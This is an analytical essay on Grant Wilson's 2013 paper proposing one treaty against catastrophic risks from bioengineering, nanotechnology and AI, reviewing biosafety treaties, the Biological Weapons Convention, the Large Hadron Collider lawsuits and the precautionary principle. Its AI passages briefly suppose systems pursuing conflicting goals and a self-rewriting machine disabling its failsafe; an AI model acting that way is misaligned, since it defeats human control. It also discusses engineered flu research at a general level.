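# Grant Wilson on using international law against existential risks from technology

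## Who Grant Wilson is and how he ranked the three technologies

Grant Wilson is an environmental lawyer who directs Earth Law Center, an organisation that campaigns for laws giving rights to rivers, forests and the rest of nature. Early in his career, he wrote *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), published in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*. It argues that bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence could each cause a global disaster, and that states should agree on one binding treaty to prevent this. The freely available text is Wilson's own version, on the website of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the research organisation he worked with at the time. Its wording, including its errors, may differ from the journal's.

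### Career

Wilson became interested in catastrophic risks through climate change. In *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, a GCRI interview conducted by its head, Seth Baum, Wilson said he had gone to law school because international law seemed the best place to tackle the largest environmental problems. He studied at Lewis & Clark Law School in Oregon. In 2010, two years before he graduated, he represented several small island states at the climate conference in Cancún, and he compared the stalled talks to watching the islands "drown in slow motion". Synthetic biology also worried him, as much for ecological as for human reasons, and he feared irreversible harm to what he called the sanctity of the earth's environment. An online profile, *Grant Wilson*, adds that his first degree was in environmental policy and that he campaigned in Kenya and Hungary.

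In June 2012 Wilson wrote to Baum asking for career advice. He had already drafted the paper on emerging technologies, which reminded Baum of the better parts of *Catastrophe*, the judge Richard Posner's book on the same subject. Baum's main criticism was that the paper did not address how to make states comply. Within months it became GCRI's first publication. The author's version calls Wilson a "Professional Associate" of the institute. GCRI later promoted him to Deputy Director, a title he held by 24 August 2013, when carbondioxide-removal.eu's *Talk/Lecture* (2013) announced a lecture by him.

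That lecture concerned geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate. In July 2012 a company dumped about 100 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific off British Columbia to feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide. GCRI's *Grant Wilson Gives Lecture on International Law for Geoengineering* reports that Wilson concluded that the treaties on dumping at sea probably, but not certainly, required Canada to have laws restricting such dumping. A request under Canada's access-to-information law showed that the government had known about the dump. The case involved a private actor, an effect nobody could predict, and a treaty whose key words were open to argument, which were much of what worried him about the other technologies.

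Since then he has worked on legal protection for nature. He co-edited a 2021 textbook on what its title calls "ecocentric law" and, according to Earth Law Center, has helped to draft legal instruments that recognise the rights of nature. In Advocate Magazine's *Grant Wilson ’12* he complains that the law defines nature as human property, so ordinary environmental statutes treat "the symptoms but not the disease". A second profile, from Lewis & Clark Law School, describes him as giving a voice to nature and other "voiceless" entities. On 3 December 2026 Earth Law Center (2026) announced free legal help for past winners of the Goldman Environmental Prize, starting with eleven in ten countries, and quoted Wilson as its executive director.

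He does not appear to have returned to artificial intelligence or catastrophic risk in print. His organisation, Earth Law Center, touched on AI indirectly in a February 2024 post, *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. It describes a bill to stop state bodies from granting legal personhood to water, land, plants, animals or AI. Whether a machine can hold rights is a very different question from whether it could cause a catastrophe.

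### What counts as a catastrophe

Wilson takes his definitions largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 volume on the subject. A global catastrophic risk is one that could do "serious damage to human well-being" on a global scale. Wilson admits that "serious" is vague, and he borrows an illustration in which an event that killed 10,000 people would not qualify but one that killed 10 million would. The illustration leaves the threshold between those figures open. The damage must affect several parts of the Earth, but not necessarily all of it. Wilson counts the Spanish flu and the two world wars as global catastrophes by this standard.

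An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that could make humans extinct or severely and permanently harm the quality of future human life. It must be global in scope, its effects must continue into later generations, and its intensity must be "terminal", which Wilson defines as fatal. That definition fits extinction but poorly fits permanent harm to the quality of life, since humans would still be alive.

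People in the field disagreed about these terms at the time. In *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Baum explained that some writers used "existential risk" only for extinction, while others, including Bostrom, used it for anything that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants achieve. "Global catastrophic risk" had an even looser meaning. Some definitions included the Second World War, while many people used the term only for lasting damage. Wilson's definitions are fairly broad, so a treaty against global catastrophic risks, as he understands them, has to cover events much less severe than extinction.

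Wilson is less consistent about probability. He describes an existential risk as a "low-probability, high impact risk", but a paragraph later he reports that Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, puts the chance of human extinction before the 22nd century at fifty per cent, which is not low. Wilson took the figure from a magazine review of Rees's book. In the book, Rees was estimating whether our present civilisation would survive the century, and it could end without everybody dying. Baum thought the estimate was sensitive to many poorly understood details, and knew of no credible figure for the total risk over the next decade or two.

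Wilson's argument does not really need a probability figure, though. He writes that AI poses a catastrophic and existential risk even if the chance of its coming about is "enormously low". A technology qualifies by the size of the harm it could do. That test is easy to pass, and a sceptic can agree that all three technologies pass it but still ask whether the danger is likely enough to justify a treaty.

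### The three premises

Wilson's case for the treaty rests on three premises. The first is that a technology poses such a risk. The second is that existing international rules either don't cover these technologies or do too little about their dangers. The third is that a convention based on the precautionary principle (roughly, that protective measures can be warranted even when the science is uncertain) could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The reason to work internationally, as he told Baum, is that a dangerous technology in any one country can harm every other.

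"Acceptable level" is a modest aim. In the abstract of the same article, Wilson writes more boldly of "ensuring that low-probability, high-risk disasters never materialize". No treaty could promise that, so it is fairer to test his proposal against the modest aim.

### A ranking by date

Wilson ranks the three technologies by when they become dangerous, not by how many people they would kill or how likely they are to do so. He asks whether each technology, as it stood in 2012, could already cause a catastrophe, and he answers with a firm yes only for bioengineering.

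His reasons concern how easy the technology is to obtain as much as how powerful it is. Researchers had engineered a bird flu virus to spread through the air, which showed him what the science could do. Meanwhile, the price and the skill required were falling. Public databases held the genetic sequences. Companies would print custom DNA in strands long enough for certain viruses, and an untrained buyer could get the strands within six weeks for a few thousand dollars. DNA printing machines were listed on eBay, and high-school students were entering engineered organisms in an international competition. Wilson concludes that accidental escape and deliberate release are both present dangers.

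The evidence for an accident is better than the evidence for an attack. Wilson's deadliest precedent for bioterrorism is the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but the cult used sarin, which is a chemical weapon. A reader pointed this out in the comments when GCRI announced the paper. The attack still shows that a private group may want mass death, but not that one can cause it with a biological weapon.

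Wilson also discusses a future biological danger, the inheritable alteration of human beings. Enhanced people might come to see the rest as "fit for slavery or slaughter", a phrase he takes from the bioethicist George Annas and colleagues, or ordinary people might attack them first. This is the most speculative part of his discussion of biological dangers. He supports it with the finding that simple genetic changes lengthen the lives of worms and mice, and with the prospect of "designer babies". He accepts that the two groups might live together in harmony, but does not think this possibility justifies ignoring a catastrophic outcome.

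Wilson's assessment of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at between one and a hundred billionths of a metre, is mixed. He follows a common division into four generations. The first consists of passive materials, such as the particles in sunscreen and the coatings on non-stick pans, and was already in more than 800 products. The second, structures that respond to their surroundings, existed only in laboratories, where one device had delivered a drug to inflamed brain cells in rabbits. The last two are complete machines with thousands of working parts and, eventually, molecular manufacturing, in which tiny devices would build any product that could be designed, atom by atom. These existed only as computer models, but he expected them within a few decades.

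Today's nanomaterials worry him because a substance can behave differently when its particles are that small. They may pass into lungs, blood vessels or plant cells, and we can infer little about their safety from that of the bulk material. If such particles became pervasive and then turned out to be very harmful, the damage could be serious and global. He doubts that a toxic product would end the human race or permanently ruin its future, so he counts nanomaterials as a possible catastrophic risk but not an existential one. His summary is a little inconsistent with this, since it says that nanotechnology poses only a future risk. Products containing nanomaterials were already on sale when he wrote, although any discovery that they were dangerous was still to come.

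Wilson finds that nanomachines pose risks both from accidents and from use as weapons. Designers would probably make the machines copy themselves to produce useful quantities, and the copying might run out of control, in the worst case covering the Earth in replicators known as "grey goo". Wilson also reports the opposing view that this is extremely unlikely and that weapons are the nearer danger. On that view, the weapons would be more destructive than any nuclear or biological agent, very hard to detect, and liable to set off an arms race. The weapons scenario is much the stronger of the two because it requires only that states behave as they have before, not a runaway accident, though the technology would still have to exist.

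Wilson also treats artificial intelligence as a future risk. The AI of 2012 was, in his words, "nowhere near the level" that would pose a catastrophic risk. His examples are a robot that adjusted its comedy routine to the audience, Google's self-driving car, which had driven 140,000 miles, and the IBM machines that beat champions at chess and *Jeopardy*. In *Emerging Technologies*, a popular version of the argument that adds geoengineering to the list, Wilson (2012) classes all of these as "Weak AI", as opposed to the "Strong AI" that would match or surpass human intelligence.

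Wilson relies on forecasters who expected major advances, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that "the Singularity" would arrive by 2045, when machines that design better machines would have far surpassed human intelligence. Wilson takes these dates from an article in *Time* and supports Kurzweil's credibility by citing his nineteen honorary doctorates and praise from Bill Gates. He also concedes that superhuman AI "seems a long way off", citing an estimate that one human brain had as much processing power as all the world's general-use computers in 2007 combined.

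His other main authority was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the author's version of the paper, Wilson writes that Peter Thiel helped to establish it, and that it teaches students and executives and develops AI. A commenter told GCRI that none of this was true. The reply was that all versions had been corrected, but the text on GCRI's site still has the sentence. The error is small, and the journal's fact-checkers may well have caught it, but it concerns the organisation he relies on most in his pages about AI.

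Wilson lists the dangers of AI briefly. Optimists at the time hoped to build "Friendly AI", with human-compatible values coded in, but Wilson answers that some individuals and companies would not bother. A system might also malfunction, perhaps while managing nuclear weapons or transport. It might pursue goals that seemed benevolent but conflicted with human interests, or compete with people for scarce resources. A system able to rewrite its own program would also be hard to predict or control. Wilson gives each danger a sentence or two and does not say which matters most, so the passage is more a list of possibilities than an argument that any one of them will happen.

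### The ranking in 2026

Wilson gave nanotechnology and AI the same label, "future", but they have since developed differently. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a self-replicating nanomachine or a general-purpose molecular factory. The nanotechnology in wide use is still mostly materials and particles, including very valuable ones such as the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in the main Covid-19 vaccines. The label still fits grey goo and undetectable super-weapons, and the few decades he allowed have not passed.

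With AI the label has become harder to apply. The machines Wilson listed in 2012 each did one job: telling jokes, driving or playing chess. A single language model now in everyday use can hold a conversation, translate and write computer programs. It is much less obvious than in 2012 that AI is far from a dangerous level, though these abilities are not a catastrophe by his measure and don't prove that one is near.

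Wilson relied heavily on Kurzweil, whose predicted date for human-level artificial intelligence, the end of the 2020s, was about seventeen years away when Wilson wrote and is about three years away now. The forecast may be wrong, and Wilson also cited the biologist Denis Bray's view that the body's biochemical processes far surpass anything a programmed machine can do. But anyone who relies on Kurzweil as much as Wilson did can hardly keep treating AI as a distant worry.

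Wilson treated AI as a future risk because the machines were not yet capable enough. That reason was sound when a joke-telling robot counted as a milestone, but it weakens with each stronger model. Anyone who argues that AI is not yet a present danger has to rely more and more on safeguards to make the case.

Bioengineering is the only one of the three technologies whose treaties Wilson examines in detail, because he saw no immediate threat from the other two. He covers nanotechnology and AI in half a sentence, calling them "essentially unregulated at international law".

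## Why he found existing treaties and courts inadequate

Wilson relies mainly on one example to support his second premise, that existing international rules do too little. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The natural virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but only 346 in all, because it seldom passes from person to person. An engineered strain might spread between people more easily.

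Wilson repeats an estimate that a seasonal flu this deadly would kill 20 million Americans a year, or one in fifteen. The estimate appears to assume the 60 per cent death rate, which he admits is too high because many infections go unreported. But even at a far lower rate, a pandemic would be terrible.

The researchers argued that the virus might change in the same way naturally, and that it was better to find out first. Wilson is more interested in who had the power to supervise them. American and European guidelines recommended the highest level of containment for such work, but they were not binding and neither laboratory met them. An American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* not to print the findings in full, but it could not compel them. The studies were published by the end of 2012, with the board's support.

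He also has to show that viruses escape from laboratories, and several of his cases are sound. Smallpox from a laboratory killed a woman working on the floor above in 1978, SARS infected people through laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and foot-and-mouth disease probably leaked from a faulty pipe in Britain in 2007. But he is wrong to say that "many scientists" believe the swine flu pandemic of the late 2000s began in a Chinese laboratory. He seems to have confused it with the 1977 outbreak of H1N1 flu, which scientists have long suspected came from a laboratory or vaccine trial. In that outbreak, a strain almost identical to those of the 1950s returned after a twenty-year absence. The 2009 virus was a new mixture of genes from pig flu viruses, and the usual view is that it arose in pigs.

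His argument holds without the swine flu example, but that pandemic was the only accident he cites that had global effects. He also quotes the chemist Richard Ebright's prediction that the engineered bird flu would "inevitably escape, and within a decade", but nobody has reported an escape in the fifteen years since.

### The biodiversity treaties

The Convention on Biological Diversity is the main treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. Article 8(g) requires each party, "as far as possible and appropriate", to have some means of controlling the risks from the use and release of living modified organisms. These are organisms with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Wilson argues that the bird flu virus is one. Nobody released it, but he thinks keeping and studying it counts as "use", because a later protocol to the convention describes work inside a secure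 facility as "contained use". A state that left its private laboratories unregulated could therefore be in breach.

The clause concerns organisms "likely to have adverse environmental impacts" that could affect biodiversity, with human health as a further consideration. A virus that kills birds may well qualify, but it is less clear that one that kills only people would, and he does not address this difficulty.

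Even if the clause applies, Wilson objects that it sets no specific requirements. The convention has no rules on laboratory safeguards, staff training or monitoring, and no way to enforce such rules. In his popular article, Wilson adds that some countries sought a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms in 2012, but the final text only urged countries to take a precautionary approach.

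The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which supplements the convention, is more detailed, but Wilson finds it too focused on trade. He quotes Article 4 as applying the protocol to the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms, and argues that "transboundary" modifies every item in the list. On that reading, the protocol does not cover an experiment that stays in one country.

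Wilson misquotes Article 4, at least in the author's version of his paper. The article refers to "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use". The list he gives comes from Article 2, which requires parties to ensure that all those activities are carried out in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity, and which does not mention borders. The protocol therefore applies to domestic laboratories, but its terms are almost as general as those of Article 8(g), so his objection that states have no specific duties still stands.

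Wilson's case is stronger on the protocol's rules for assessing risk. Each state decides which risks are acceptable based on its own "protection goals", as the official guidance calls them. This may work for crops, since the United States can grow modified maize while European countries refuse it. But it does not work for a contagious virus, because one country's lax laboratory endangers everybody else. This is the best argument in his survey for a common standard, and it does not depend on how one reads Article 4.

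Wilson says that if a modified organism escapes across a border, the state responsible only has to notify the countries affected. This is overstated, since Article 16, which Wilson himself cites, requires parties to take "appropriate measures" to prevent such escapes. However, each government can decide for itself which measures are appropriate.

Another agreement, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, covers liability for damage from modified organisms. It needed forty parties to take effect, and in April 2012 it had two. The supplementary protocol entered into force on 5 March 2018 and now has 55 parties, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Cartagena Protocol's official information service. Malta was the most recent to ratify it, in June 2025.

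Adding members to the agreement does not resolve Wilson's main objection, that liability comes too late when the damage is a global catastrophe. No laboratory could pay for such damage either. But the agreement also requires action before any damage occurs, and Wilson dismisses that part too quickly. He writes that operators must act only where there is a "significant likelihood" of damage, and that an improbable catastrophe never meets this test. The Biosafety Clearing-House gives the test as "sufficient likelihood", and what counts as sufficient could reasonably depend on how bad the damage would be. Damage would also no longer be improbable once a lethal virus had escaped from a laboratory.

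The absence of the United States from both treaties is a bigger gap than any of these clauses. The country signed the biodiversity convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, and it is not a party to the Cartagena Protocol, as confirmed by the *United States of America* page in AMPEID, a database of infectious disease policies. One of the two bird flu laboratories Wilson discusses was in Wisconsin, so neither treaty bound the government responsible for it.

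### The Biological Weapons Convention

Wilson thinks the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a disarmament treaty, does more to prevent attacks than accidents. Its members promise never to develop or keep biological agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty allowed Fouchier's experiment because its stated purpose, preparing for a natural pandemic, was protective.

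Article III bars members from helping anyone make biological weapons, and Wilson thinks this might apply to a state that allowed dangerous findings to be published. But Article X protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and he concludes that it exempts this kind of research. In 2006 and 2011 the members called on one another to improve laboratory safety and security, but neither call was binding.

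Wilson's plainest factual error concerns this treaty. His popular article says that the United States had ratified none of the three agreements he discusses, and in his interview with Baum he lists the weapons convention among those it had failed to ratify. But President Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) records. The United States is also one of the three governments with which other states deposit their ratifications. In the academic paper, Wilson correctly says only that the United States is outside the biodiversity convention and the Cartagena Protocol.

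The error matters because it obscures the American objection, which was to inspection. The United States accepted the ban itself decades ago. Members spent seven years negotiating a protocol to create an inspection regime, until the Bush administration withdrew from the talks in 2001. It argued that the protocol would be ineffective, harm research on biological defence and raise costs for industry. The Obama administration also opposed the protocol, arguing that a state could easily pass off forbidden work as legitimate.

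Wilson's other practical objection was that dangerous work could move to countries outside the treaty, which had 165 members by his count. That objection is much weaker now that nearly every state has joined. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 189 members. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a total of 190 and reports that Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Somebody who wanted to repeat the bird flu experiment would not need to leave a member state anyway, because the treaty permits such research.

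The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system of verification. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 but still engineered a highly virulent, antibiotic-resistant form of anthrax. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, mention the anthrax only as an example of what the technology can do, but it is better evidence that violations can go undetected under a ban without inspections.

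CBW Events (2026), a reporting service that follows the negotiations, points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to prove, because states may have had other reasons to avoid weapons that are difficult to control. Still, this history suggests that Wilson goes too far when he treats rules without enforcement as nearly worthless.

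Talks on strengthening the treaty have resumed, with compliance and verification among the working group's seven subjects, but progress is slow. SIPRI reports that a procedural deadlock at the end of 2025 kept the group from adopting a substantive report. That year the United States also invited other countries to join its own initiative, which would use AI to help verify compliance. The August 2026 session produced only a brief procedural report and more revisions to a draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

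The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that the convention's working group had five days of negotiation left. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists them as 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even a successful outcome would mostly concern weapons. Inspectors would have done their job once they confirmed that the bird flu work was peaceful, even though the virus would be no less likely to escape.

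### Altering human beings

Wilson deals briefly with heritable changes to human genes, the future biological danger on his list. The strongest instrument he finds is the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Article 13 forbids interventions that aim to alter the genes of a person's descendants, and the official commentary recognises a danger to the human species as a whole. But the convention is regional, and by Wilson's count only 29 of the council's 47 members had signed up to it. His worry about geography was borne out in 2018, when the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos in China, where the European ban did not apply. A Chinese court imprisoned him under national law, but only after the children had been born.

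Wilson also considers whether creating a new kind of human could be a crime against humanity, a suggestion he attributes to Francis Fukuyama. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires such crimes to be part of an attack "directed against any civilian population". Wilson accepts that a scientific programme could conceivably count as an "attack", since most states do not think the term requires force. He seems right, though, that researchers trying to improve people are not directing anything against them, and that if enhanced humans later oppressed the rest, that would be a separate act.

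### What the survey leaves out

Wilson does not discuss Security Council resolution 1540, which was adopted in 2004 and binds every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring biological weapons. The resolution addresses the bioterrorism he fears, but it would not have covered the bird flu laboratories, which were not trying to make a weapon. International law did lack specific, binding safety rules for dangerous research with a legitimate purpose, but this gap is narrower than the one he suggests.

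Wilson gives nanotechnology and AI only half a sentence. His footnotes repeatedly cite Robert Pinson's article *Is Nanotechnology Prohibited by the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions?*, but he never addresses the question in its title. A tiny machine that delivered a toxin, for instance, might well fall under one of those conventions. Wilson may still be right that international law hardly regulates either technology, though some lawyers now argue that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI. He proposes a treaty covering all three technologies, but his paper establishes a gap in existing law only for bioengineering.

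### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

His second example is the court cases over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which the European physics laboratory CERN smashes particles together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would convert all the Earth's matter into a super-dense lump. They went to court in several countries and lost each time.

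In the American case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked for an order to stop the Large Hadron Collider. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires an actual injury or a credible threat of one. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Wagner had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", and that the destruction of the Earth was too speculative to give him standing. Germany's Constitutional Court found the theories behind another claim unsubstantiated, although it recommended a conference on safety. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving reasons.

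(Wilson describes the German claimant, Gabriele Schröter, as a biochemist known to some as the father of chaos theory. That sounds much more like Otto Rössler, who brought the European case and whose interview is Wilson's source.)

Wilson infers that courts cannot deal with improbable catastrophes. They consider how likely a harm is, but not how large. His inference is reasonable for the American test. If the chance of destroying the Earth were one in 50 million, a figure he attributes to Martin Rees, the expected toll among the seven billion people then alive would be 140 deaths. At one in 10,000, it would be 700,000. No individual plaintiff would face a likely injury in either case, and the American judges would presumably have dismissed both.

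One reply is that the courts were right because the physics was sound. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet while one made in the collider stayed inside it, so physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes and have survived. Judges with no training in physics had good reason to trust that argument over the objections of a few dissenters.

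To show that courts are inadequate, Wilson would need an example of a court dismissing a lawsuit over a real danger, and he does not have one. He can fairly say that the American judges reached the right result without examining the physics. A plaintiff with excellent evidence of a small but real risk might have lost in the same way.

The collider is also a poor test of courts in general. One reason the trial court gave for dismissing the American case was that the government's part in a European project was not a "major federal action" under the environmental statute. Courts can treat a dangerous domestic laboratory differently. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a ruling against the state's approval of an environmental report on a high-security laboratory in Boston, because the report had not properly considered the escape of a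 contagious organism. The judges were able to deal with the risk of a low-probability disaster of the kind that worries Wilson.

Wilson also infers that scientists should not assess the risks of their own work. CERN's scientists wrote almost all the safety reports on the collider, and they had careers, money and a possible discovery at stake. Their reports found no danger. Wilson says outside estimates "obviously contradict" this, citing Rees's estimate of one in 50 million and a range of one in 10,000 to one in a million that he attributes to Toby Ord.

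The second of these is not really an estimate of the collider's physical danger. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, is about how far to trust very small probabilities in general, with the collider as a test case. When experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they mean that this is the chance if their reasoning is correct. The full probability has two parts:

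P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument leaves a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument is then one in a million, however small the experts' own estimate was. But someone has to guess both numbers, because physics cannot supply them. A range like the one Wilson quotes therefore reflects confidence in an argument more than the physics of black holes. Ord and his colleagues concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final, but they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

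Their reasoning supports Wilson better than the numbers do. If the main risk is an undetected mistake, a second group of experts should check the work, preferably one with nothing to gain from the result. The collider broke down nine days after it started, when a faulty electrical connection melted and about a ton of helium burst into the tunnel. Repairs took 14 months. Four engineering reviews had missed the fault, which shows that capable people can check something repeatedly and still get it wrong, though it has no bearing on whether black holes are dangerous.

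Independent review is harder to arrange than Wilson allows. He concedes in a footnote that outside scientists eventually reviewed at least one of CERN's reports. Anyone able to check such a report is likely to be a physicist, and most physicists wanted the collider to run. The bird flu experiments illustrate his point better. The biosecurity board was separate from the laboratories and had the expertise to disagree with them, but it learned of the work only after the virus existed, and it could only advise.

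## The treaty he proposed and how it would work

Wilson proposes an international regulator with legal power over all three technologies. He outlines a treaty with seven parts: the precautionary principle, a body of experts, judicial review, public participation, rules for scientists, laboratory safeguards and oversight of publications. He also considers extending existing treaties instead, but states did not write them with global catastrophes in mind, and he thinks they would have to be "radically transformed".

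### One treaty for every country and every technology

Wilson wants every country to join the treaty, partly because dangerous work can move to countries that stay out. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first person to clone a human being, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. Countries outside the treaty might also become the only ones with a dangerous technology, and countries racing each other might sacrifice safety for speed. A country that regulates alone also puts its own companies at a disadvantage.

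These are good reasons, although Seed never carried out his threat. But they also show how much damage a few countries could do by staying out. Baum and Wilson concede that an outright ban could leave a dangerous technology in the hands of rogue actors, and that governments may want to keep it for defence. Joining a ban on a new weapon is therefore risky until nearly every country has joined. Laboratory safety rules don't have this problem, because a country that contains its viruses properly gives no advantage to one that doesn't.

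Wilson wanted one treaty to cover the technologies together, mainly because he expected them to merge. His examples include a weapon that releases a lethal organism when it detects certain genes in its victim, and an AI that invents new organisms or nanomachines. With separate treaties, it might be unclear which one applied. He also wanted states to be able to add new dangers later without negotiating another treaty.

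Baum (2013), in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, gives more practical reasons for a single regime. It would need only one forecasting team, one policy on whistleblowers and one standard for what laboratories must disclose. He also argues that the risks have a common source. Climate change comes from the ordinary actions of people everywhere, whereas a new pathogen comes from a few researchers, so a regulator knows whom to watch. This argument fits engineered viruses and advanced AI but fits nanomaterials less well, because the harm Wilson feared from them could come from millions of people using sunscreen.

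The idea of a single regulator was not new. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies. Hughes (2007) had proposed a global regime to spread genetic, molecular and information technology safely and fairly.

### Forms of precaution

The precautionary principle has at least twenty definitions, according to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Wilson cites. Wilson sorts the versions found in treaties by what they require states to do.

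Under the negative version, as in Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention, scientific uncertainty "should not be used as a reason for postponing" action. Wilson objects that this does not require governments to act. He is a little unfair to the article, which also states that governments should take precautionary measures, but "should" makes that a recommendation too.

Other treaties make precaution an exception to a rule. For example, Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a country restrict trade when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, even if the normal trade rules would forbid it. Each country then chooses its own level of protection. Wilson rejects this approach for global catastrophes because one careless country endangers all the others.

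He prefers an affirmative version, in which uncertainty obliges states to act. His model is CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. He quotes a rule in its "Annex 4" that, when uncertain, parties "shall" act in the best interest of conserving the species. As a result, states can take a species off Appendix I, the list of those threatened with extinction, only by first moving it to Appendix II, where trade controls are looser. They must then monitor the effects of trade before they can remove it entirely.

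Wilson cites Annex 4 as part of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), but it belongs to Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16), the revised form of a resolution that the member states first adopted in 1994. The convention itself contains no such rule. CITES describes its resolutions as recommendations on how to apply the convention, so Wilson's best example of obligatory precaution is formally non-binding. He says that states are less likely to comply with non-binding rules.

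The rule guides votes that do have binding effects, but it is vague. Zain and Oldfield (2017), in *CITES CoP17*, report that many proposals to change the lists gave uncertain or insufficient information, and that the members had not agreed on clear guidance about this. The resolution also calls for measures "proportionate to the anticipated risks", a limit Wilson does not mention. That limit would be hard to apply to a technology whose risks nobody can estimate.

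### Nanorobots and failsafes

Wilson accepts that states would not agree to regulate purely speculative dangers, so his treaty would require regulation only when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk is higher than the acceptable level, a standard he takes from a European Commission policy paper. His example is a swarm of tiny robots that would search for oil underground, an idea researchers were already working on. The body of experts would review the available information. If it found reasonable grounds for concern, every state would have to restrict the robots, or even ban them until someone had studied the risks further. The developer would have to rebut the concern before continuing.

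This procedure shifts the burden of proof. The people who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider had to show a credible threat of harm, and failed. Under Wilson's treaty, they would only have had to persuade the experts that their concern was reasonable, and CERN would have had to answer it.

Wilson does not explain what would count as a rebuttal. A company barred from building the robots may be unable to run the tests that would show they are safe, so the treaty would have to allow some research under containment. Baum and Wilson suggest a more workable standard for biology, in which scientists could develop a dangerous pathogen only after showing that it was sufficiently unlikely to escape. A laboratory can provide much of the evidence for this, such as details of its equipment and safety record, before it makes the pathogen.

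Research cannot establish the probability of some risks. For these, the experts would decide how to prevent an "extremely bad worst case scenario", regardless of how likely it was. States would have to take those steps if the cost was modest and did not take money from other crucial investments. In Wilson's example, a superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons would need an approved failsafe.

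The example assumes that a cheap and reliable failsafe exists, but a machine that can rewrite its own program might disable the failsafe. The only reliable precaution might then be to keep the machine away from weapons or not build it, and a government that wanted the machine would probably not consider either a small sacrifice.

He also suggests a much stricter rule, which would restrict a technology until evidence showed that any disaster it caused would fall short of a global catastrophe. For instance, scientists could not synthesise certain highly fatal viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine worked. This rule has no limit on cost. It may also be circular, because Baum and Wilson accept that research on deadly engineered viruses may be necessary to create the vaccines.

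### Sunstein's objection

Wilson takes his worst-case rule from Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak versions of the principle because a regulator should not have to wait for decisive evidence of harm. He objects to the strong version, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry".

He objects that precautions have their own dangers. A ban on the bird flu experiments would prevent an escape, but it might leave the world less prepared for a natural outbreak. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both the experiments and the ban. It seems to give clear guidance only when people overlook one of the dangers.

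Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which Wilson draws on, offers two narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor buys an option. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for these special precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Risk, where we can assign probabilities, also differs from uncertainty, where we can't.

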